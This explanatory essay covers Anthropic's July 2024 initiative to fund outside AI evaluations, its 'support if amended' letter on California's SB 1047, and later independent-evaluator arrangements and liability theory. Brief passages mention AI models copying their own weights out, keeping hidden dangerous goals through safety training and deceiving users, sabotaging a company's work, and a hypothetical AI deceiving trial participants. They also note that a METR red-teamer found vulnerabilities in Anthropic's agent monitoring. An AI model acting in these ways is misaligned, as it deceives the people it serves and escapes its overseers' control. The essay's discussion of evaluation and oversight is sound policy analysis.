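# Anthropic in July 2024: funding third-party evaluations and the SB 1047 amendments

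## What was Anthropic doing in July 2024, and what was SB 1047?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. In mid-2024 it sold subscriptions to the Claude chatbot and charged other businesses to build products on its models. It had released its newest and most capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 June.

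SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it was still pending in July. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

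### The company's own safety policy, and the events of the month

Anthropic already had its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, bases a model's safety and security measures on what the model can do. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely patterned on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine would find. Anthropic placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with textbooks and search engines, or that have some low-level ability to act autonomously.

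The scheme depends on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under the 2023 version of the RSP, Anthropic committed to run them at every fourfold increase in effective computing power during training, and to pause if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. A weak test could therefore leave a dangerous model at the wrong level, and Anthropic judged its own results.

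On 1 July 2024, Anthropic announced an initiative to fund evaluations developed by outside organisations. On 16 July it released the Claude app for Android. In a letter dated 23 July, it told California legislators what changes to SB 1047 would win its support. The public learned of the letter on 25 July, when the news outlet Axios reported on it, so some accounts use that date instead.

### The Android app

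The Android app gave users roughly what iPhone owners already had. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Android app* (2024), lists conversations that carry over between phone and web, analysis of photos and uploaded files, and real-time translation. The app was free on all plans, and users without a paid subscription also got Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It arrived about two months after the iOS version, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic catches up with Claude LLM for Android*.

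Anthropic launched the Android app for commercial reasons. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot is now an Android app* pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT already had apps on both iOS and Android and most of the public's attention. Anthropic had struggled to attract consumers, and *Anthropic Launches Claude Android App to Expand AI Chatbot Reach* put the iOS app's "modest launch" in May at 157,000 downloads worldwide. That figure measures early interest in the app, not the number of people using Claude by July, many of whom would have come through the web.

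### Which models SB 1047 covered

The bill changed several times during 2024. Much of the July text comes from a June rewrite. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, goes through that rewrite clause by clause. Senator Wiener agreed to keep working with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on enforcement and whistleblower protection, and legislators amended the bill again on 3 July. The June wording is therefore only an approximate guide to the July bill on those two subjects.

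The duties applied to developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer.

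Committee staff estimated that the most advanced models at the time had been trained with about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. On that estimate, the bill covered no model on the market, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and would mainly affect the next generation. The European Union's AI Act had set a comparable threshold at 10^25, ten times lower.

The staff acknowledged that the fine-tuning threshold was questionable. The original developer remained responsible for a model altered by someone else until that person's fine-tuning passed 3 × 10^25 operations, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little computation. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's guidance was that behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is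 about 65 million times fewer. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of alterations. Their remedy was to let a new state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027, although only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill did not deal with bias, privacy, misinformation or most of the other complaints that people make about AI. It concerned "critical harms" that a covered model, or a modified copy of one, caused or enabled. There were four kinds:

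- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously, where the conduct would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the requisite intent;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

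Legislators also had to decide how to treat harms that could have happened without AI. An earlier draft counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Committee staff thought this too generous to developers. For example, it might have exempted an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The June rewrite instead excluded harms from information that a model gives out if that information is already public. The staff called this imperfect too, partly because the public information might have come from another advanced AI system.

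### The safety and security protocol

The central duty was to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP). Before training a covered model for the first time, a developer had to have an SSP, cybersecurity protections, and the ability to shut the model down. The SSP had to specify tests sufficient to show that neither the model nor modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to describe those tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check whether the developer had met them. It also had to explain when the developer would order a full shutdown and how the developer could amend the protocol.

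A developer's compliance with its SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", leaving open how far short of certainty a developer could stop. This mattered because there was no agreed method for showing that a large language model is safe. Senator Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in August, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

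After training, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and put reasonable safeguards in place before using or releasing it. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The previous draft had required developers only to "refrain" from release in that case, and committee staff worried that a court might read this as requiring developers only to try not to release the model.

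The developer had to give the state a copy of its SSP and review it every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance annually under penalty of perjury. Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model).

Staff at the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that none of this was onerous because it broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". An SSP does resemble Anthropic's RSP in outline, since both are written plans with tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that depend on the results. But Anthropic could rewrite the RSP when it chose and faced no state penalty for falling short of it. Under SB 1047, a similar document would have become a legal obligation, and its contents would have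 had to meet an outside standard.

### Who would have enforced it

Until 2028 a developer would mostly have certified its own compliance. From 1 January 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before it could use or release a covered model. The committee's staff wrote that the bill created no state licensing regime for AI, which is fair for the first years. The audit rule comes closer to a licence, because a developer could not release its model without the certificate, although a private auditor would issue it rather than the state.

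The Frontier Model Division (FMD), a new agency within California's Government Operations Agency, would have accredited those auditors. It would also have reviewed developers' certifications, issued guidance and safety standards, charged fees to cover its costs, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. From 2027 it would also have set the computing thresholds. Committee staff recognised that this let one agency decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to apply it, so they put the FMD under a five-member board. Academia, the AI industry and the open-source community (people who publish software and models for anyone to use and modify) would each have had one seat, and appointees of the legislature would have had the other two.

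One of the FMD's lesser tasks was to draft model jury instructions. It had to consider, among other factors, whether a developer's SSP was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers. If courts had adopted such instructions, a company with a weaker SSP than its rivals would have been in a worse position at trial.

The Attorney General could sue with only reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating the law. The June text allowed for injunctions, damages, a full shutdown and an order to delete the model. According to the committee's summary, these remedies required either actual harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The summary lists civil penalties separately, and they seem to have required only a violation. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later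 ones. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, that means fines of up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The bill relied partly on employees to report violations inside a company, because outsiders would have trouble seeing them. A developer could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about suspected non-compliance or retaliate against those who did, and it had to inform everyone working on covered models of these rights. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

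Two other parts of the bill were less central to the dispute that followed. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to help academics and startups that could not afford their own.

### Where the bill stood, and who was on each side

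SB 1047 had met little resistance in the legislature. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, it passed the Senate 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly's privacy committee 8 to 0 on 18 June, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee 9 to 1 on 2 July. The next day legislators amended it and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost the state. The full Assembly was due to vote in August.

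Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill's supporters in June included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, a number of small AI companies, and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if it was amended. The sponsors argued that voluntary commitments were too weak for risks of this size, and that the cost threshold spared startups.

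Business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, led the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements vague and some of them technically infeasible. It objected to regulating the technology instead of its high-risk applications, and warned that developers would face liability, possibly criminal, for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The warning about criminal liability presumably refers to the perjury clause.

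Some of the opposition's earlier complaints had already changed the bill. One draft let developers claim an exemption for harmless models, but they had to make that judgement before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The June rewrite resolved it by dropping the exemption, which made every covered model subject to the full duties. The rewrite also limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, in response to fears that open-source models would need a built-in kill switch. It did less to address concerns about modified copies, because a company that published its model's weights would still have had to take reasonable measures against dangerous versions that other people made from them.

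Meta had a stake in that last point because it released its Llama models in this way. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and rely on standards that did not exist, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not appear under their own names among the registered supporters or opponents in June. Anthropic set out its position on 23 July, when the bill was before the Appropriations Committee and could still be amended.

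## What did Anthropic offer to fund, and what came of it?

Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to build evaluations because it thought there were too few good ones. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, its announcement of 1 July 2024, says that tests relevant to safety are hard to make and that demand for them is outpacing supply.

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) had argued for a larger system of tests that the public would broadly trust and that would apply to every developer of frontier models, like the product safety tests for food, medicine, cars and aircraft. It called the testing that Anthropic and other developers did under their own policies "insufficient" because that testing relied on decisions made by single private companies. Anthropic expected the law eventually to require some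 form of third-party testing before a company could deploy a model widely.

Anthropic suggested that companies first put their models through a fast, automated screen, tuned to favour false alarms over missed dangers. Anything the screen flagged would go to a slower examination, probably led by human experts. Private firms, universities and governments could all do some of the testing, with governments handling the tests that depend on classified knowledge. Anthropic said the tests had to be accurate, or they would achieve nothing, and easy to administer, or they would favour rich companies.

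Such a regime needs people to build tests, run them and audit the developer. Building a test means writing the questions or tasks and working out how to score them. Running it requires access to the model, ideally before release. Auditing means checking from the developer's records and staff whether it did what it said it would. The July initiative paid for building tests. A developer can run an outsider's test in private and interpret the score itself, so the initiative could improve Anthropic's tests without having anyone else judge the results.

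### What Anthropic would pay for

The top priority was tests that would help place a model at the right AI Safety Level. Anthropic asked for proposals on six subjects:

- Cyber operations. Tests would measure whether a model can find vulnerabilities, write exploits and move through a network after breaking in, at the level of a sophisticated attacker. Anthropic suggested new "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, with no solutions available online.
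- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The concern was that a model might greatly help people make such weapons, or design worse ones. Proposals had to aim at the steps that actually hold weapon-makers back.
- Autonomy. This covered AI research work at the level of a junior, median or expert engineer, and a model's ability to acquire money and computing power or to copy its own weights out of the company.
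- Other national security risks. Anthropic left this open and asked applicants to describe the threat themselves and connect it to something measurable.
- Social manipulation. Applicants needed a theory of how persuasive models make disinformation worse than it already is, and a way to isolate the model's contribution.
- Misalignment. Anthropic's own research had found that models can, in some circumstances, learn dangerous goals, keep them through safety training and deceive users about them. It wanted tests for deception that could get around an organisation's security.

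Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous conduct were also the harms that SB 1047 singled out. Persuasion had no counterpart in the bill.

A second group of evaluations had less to do with catastrophe. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and long tasks that would challenge graduate students, going beyond GPQA, an existing set of difficult questions designed so that a web search does not reveal the answers. Some would test tacit knowledge, which people normally learn by working in a laboratory. Anthropic also asked for tests in more languages, tests of the filters that detect harmful outputs, and careful measures of social effects such as discrimination, emotional dependence and economic disruption.

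The rest of the money was for tools. Few people have both deep knowledge of a subject and the coding and AI experience needed to build a test, so Anthropic proposed to fund software that would let experts such as virologists write one without programming. It also wanted large sets of sample answers with correct scores attached, to check whether one model can reliably grade another. Finally, it wanted to make it easier to run uplift trials, which are controlled trials that compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model.

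### What makes an evaluation good

Anthropic published ten principles for applicants, based on its own trial and error. Most guard against a specific way a score can be misleading.

Memorisation is the best-known problem. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, and if that text includes a test and its answers, a model can score well by recalling them. Anthropic therefore advised developers to keep tests out of the training data where possible. It also advised them to go beyond multiple choice, for example by checking whether code runs, because a model can pick the right option without being able to do the work.

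A score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline. If a model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, that is worrying if practising virologists average 30 percent, and much less so if they average 95. Anthropic recommended testing human experts on the same material. It also recommended having experts write or review the questions, because a non-specialist may not notice that a question is trivial or that its official answer is wrong.

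The tasks also had to be hard enough to be relevant to ASL-3 or ASL-4, or to expert human performance, because a test that existing models already pass cannot show when a future one becomes dangerous. Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 questions to 100, though it accepted that a small, high-quality test also has value. More questions reduce random error. A model whose true accuracy is 50% can easily score ten points too high or too low on 100 questions, but only about one point on 10,000. Tests also had to run with little setup, which matters to a company that repeats them during training. They needed good documentation so that other people could reproduce results and see a test's known weaknesses.

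Anthropic asked developers to start with one to five questions, run a model on them and read the transcripts, so that they would not build thousands of bad questions. It had found that these steps often revealed that a test was too easy or measured the wrong thing.

The hardest principle to satisfy is the last, that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that a major incident could follow. Anthropic acknowledged that when models did well, the experts usually concluded that doing well on that version of the test was not enough to worry them. The experts may often have been right, but a company's thresholds don't bind it to much if it can decide, after a model scores high, that the test was the wrong one. Agreeing in advance on what a high score would mean partly prevents this.

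### An uplift trial in practice

Experts worry that access to a model could let people do something dangerous that they otherwise could not, and uplift trials come closest to measuring whether it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

Two philanthropic funders, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, funded the trial together with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded. The funders advised on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it. Judging by its acknowledgements, the trial did not come from Anthropic's initiative, though they thank staff at Anthropic and five other AI companies for help with design and operations.

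Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

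AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Smaller measures favoured the AI group. About 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80 percent to 63 percent. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached each of 21 of them. The models were weaker at DNA assembly, where they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more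 helpful than any single model.

The null result is weak evidence of safety, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the data were consistent with AI doing anything from cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Pooling all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a moderate one is quite possible. They warned against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and better tools could help more.

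The trial also shows why Anthropic wanted to pay for the infrastructure for such studies, and hoped for regular trials with thousands of participants. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that a model had doubled a 6.6 percent success rate. This trial had fewer than half that many people in total, yet took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. The results came out six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A company deciding whether to release a model next month cannot wait for a study like this, so it will mostly rely on quicker tests and use occasional trials to check what the test scores mean.

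### The terms, and some objections

Applicants sent proposals through an online form, and Anthropic reviewed them as they arrived instead of setting a deadline. It offered "a range of funding options" suited to each project's stage, but did not state an overall budget or a typical grant size. Selected developers could also work directly with its specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expected most evaluations to need several rounds of revision.

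One objection is that Anthropic chose which risks counted. It defined the safety levels, ranked the subjects and picked the winning proposals, so an organisation that thought the company was worried about the wrong things had little reason to apply. Anthropic was commissioning tests for its own policy, although the list of subjects was fairly broad and the open national security category invited applicants to bring their own threat models. The company had conceded in March that it was "not an impartial actor" on the related question of which models are safe to release openly.

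Anthropic also stood to gain commercially, because a developer can use a hard test of scientific reasoning to find weaknesses in its product as well as dangers. This seems a smaller problem for the weapons and misalignment tests than for the science and multilingual tests, which any AI company would want for ordinary business reasons. Close contact with Anthropic's staff probably improved the tests but made the people who built them less independent.

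Anthropic said it wanted to benefit the whole field, but it did not say how it would share the finished evaluations or the results. It did not claim exclusive rights in its published terms, so a developer could apparently have distributed its test or sold it to other companies and governments, unless an individual contract prevented this. Full publication would have had drawbacks too, because public questions tend to end up in training data and a detailed test of weapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon.

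Anthropic also did not promise to name the organisations it funded or to report on what they produced, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone which later evaluations it paid for. The public record is much better for outside tests of Anthropic's models and outside reviews of its safety claims, which the initiative did not offer to fund.

### From building tests to examining the company

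Much of that record concerns METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's *Updates* include an October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and several reviews of later risk reports. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In September METR published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

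Anthropic widened this access on 15 October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The announcement came a month after Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

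This arrangement goes well beyond commissioning a test and addresses some of the objections to the 2024 initiative. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in preset categories, and EconoTimes noted that Anthropic decides what falls within them. According to Сизов's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

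On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. METR wrote in the assessment that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

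A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White declined to give it the full report, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can check that an independent group saw the evidence and learn what it concluded, but for the most important parts they have to trust the group's judgement. This is still considerably better than trusting Anthropic alone. But the arrangement is voluntary, so it only partly addresses Anthropic's own complaint in March 2024 about safety testing that depends on individual firms' decisions. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

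California has begun to set rules for third-party evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), which cites his official statement. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they examine. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says it starts on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency, which would have housed SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, will direct the framework.

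AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 does not require developers to undergo assessments, whereas the July 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required audits from 2028. MLex (2026) called AB 1405 and SB 813 a first step towards the infrastructure that future audit requirements would need.

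## What did the SB 1047 letter propose, and does its argument hold?

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the July 2024 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied Senator Wiener. The letter was labelled "support if amended", as Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. Anthropic committed to supporting a version with all of its proposed changes, and wrote that it "may or may not" support one with only some of them.

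Anthropic agreed with the bill's purpose. Dempsey wrote that most AI systems of the day could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that this was very likely to change in the near future. He wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a plan like an SSP, be honest with the public about how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. Much of what he wanted to remove concerned how the state would check those plans, including the new Frontier Model Division and most of the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. He also objected to provisions he thought did little to prevent catastrophes, such as rules on the pricing of computing power.

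### The deterrence model

Anthropic called its alternative a deterrence model. It had three parts:

1. A developer whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, but would decide for itself what to put in it.
2. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to develop, publish or implement an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
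3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP would count in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Senator Wiener liked most of these suggestions but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement.

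A hypothetical developer, Larch, spends $200 million, excluding labour, on a model large enough for the bill to cover. Under its thin SSP, Larch tests for weapons knowledge with 50 multiple-choice questions and never checks what the model can do after fine-tuning.

Under the July bill, this SSP would probably itself have been a violation, because it ignored modified copies and could hardly have given reasonable assurance against critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued before anything went wrong and sought a penalty of up to about $20 million for a first violation. From 2028, Larch would also have needed an auditor's certificate to release the model.

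Larch would not have broken any rule under Anthropic's proposal, because it wrote, published and followed an SSP. The state could have stepped in only if Larch had skipped its 50 questions, lied about them or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

If terrorists fine-tuned the model and used it to make a pathogen that killed hundreds of people, Larch would be in serious trouble under either version. Under Anthropic's version, the victims' lawyers could point to other developers that tested fine-tuned copies and caught the danger. They would also have to show the missing test contributed materially to the attack. If every other developer's SSP was just as weak, Larch would have a fairly good defence.

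### The reasoning behind it

Anthropic's argument for this model has five steps:

- Companies do not have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so some regulation is necessary.
- Nobody yet knows what best practice is. Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting the RSP, and its first use on a product launch still turned up many ambiguities.
- A new state agency would therefore be at serious risk of writing bad rules. It would have a broad and vague mandate, no experience of building frontier models, and possibly a political agenda.
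- Liability for actual catastrophes would push developers to use their own knowledge and to change their safeguards as they learned more.
- Developers can fairly bear this liability because they can do something about misuse. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse.

Together these make a reasonable case against detailed rules. They make a much weaker case for leaving a bad SSP alone until people die.

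### If nobody knows best practice

Anthropic had good grounds for its claim about best practice, given the shortage of good safety tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, went further in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that no set of rules short of a ban on models above a certain capability level could ensure safety. He also expected even highly skilled regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax, because they understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them.

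Rules can also become outdated quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observed that many legal thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, even though those models were plainly at the frontier. These models gain much of their ability from training after the main run.

But the July bill was less prescriptive than Anthropic made it sound. It set out what an SSP had to achieve and left developers to choose the tests. The greater danger was what the Frontier Model Division might have written later. Anthropic warned that the agency could harm startups, but the cost threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Governments can also hire people who know the technology, as Britain did for its AI Safety Institute.

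The lack of established practice also weakens Anthropic's remedy. Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, and Weil pointed out that negligence would require developers to follow only well-established safety practices. If there are none, a court has little to compare a weak SSP with. Anthropic expected best practice to emerge as companies published and revised their plans. That is plausible, but liability would then be weakest in the early years, and Anthropic thought dangerous models might arrive soon.

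Weil preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This would give developers a reason to look for new safety measures as well as adopt known ones. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, which Anthropic's proposal would have required them to do.

Judges and juries would probably know less about AI than a specialist agency. Weil, responding to a similar worry about juries setting damages, argued that they decide later and with better evidence. By then a particular system has failed in a particular way, and each side can bring in experts. Courts are probably also harder for an industry to capture than a small agency. Weil's argument is decent for accidents that society can absorb and learn from, but for the largest ones the better evidence comes too late.

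### Losses larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how an inability to pay affects incentives.

In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability, *p(x)*, of an accident that would cause a loss of *L*. The best choice for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a company with assets of *y*, where *y* is smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it is liable for every accident it causes and considers only its expected costs, it minimises *x + p(x)y* and spends too little on care.

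A company worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so liability works roughly as intended. If the damage is $400 billion, the company can pay at most 1.25 percent of it. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of such a catastrophe from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The measure would be worth $400 million to society but only $5 million to the company.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, the standard that Anthropic proposed. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so meeting the standard removes its whole expected liability instead of only reducing it. If reasonable care requires the measure in this example, adopting it saves the company 0.3 percent of $5 billion, or $15 million. The company would then buy the measure for $10 million, which it would not do under strict liability. It would still not buy the measure for $100 million, although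 the benefit to society is four times that cost. Shavell's result also assumes that courts know the right level of care, while Anthropic's argument is based on the claim that nobody knows it.

How much this matters depends on how large the harms are likely to be. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, and many startups probably could not. Anthropic may be an exception among the startups, because it might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout used valuations from 2025, which change fast,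 but a $400 billion loss, twenty times larger, would strain even the richest companies.

Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that other distortions matter more than an inability to pay. These include the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that rivals benefit from any one company's safety research. Some also make liability a weaker deterrent, because a company that underestimates a risk will also underestimate what it might have to pay.

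Dempsey presented this feature of the proposal as a benefit. Honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, he wrote, could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, called the line "jaw-dropping", according to Lovely's follow-up article, *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024). Most of the peril would fall on other people, and the threat of liability does little to change the behaviour of a company that is sure the catastrophe won't happen. When legislators adopted some similar limits on enforcement in August, Cohen was less worried about their practical effect, because he expected lawyers to scare most companies into complying anyway.

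### Insurance and punitive damages

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect developers and charge more for bad practices. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. This would help with companies that are skeptical of the risk, since the insurer would set the price based on its own view of the risk.

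Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and reduce it otherwise. AI insurers would have trouble observing care because they would face the same shortage of good tests as everyone else.

Trout added that existing policies exclude or cap most catastrophic losses, and that a suitable market is unlikely to form without a legal mandate. Ideally, the mandate would lead to a specialised mutual insurer covering a few major developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company that stands to gain from such rules but did not fund the research. Even with a mandate, commercial cover would fall far short of $400 billion.

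Weil's other remedy is to impose punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it is still able to pay. He imagined an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

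Weil accepted that this works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to happen first. Courts or legislators would also have to relax the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. He was scheduled to argue for both remedies again in February 2026, according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

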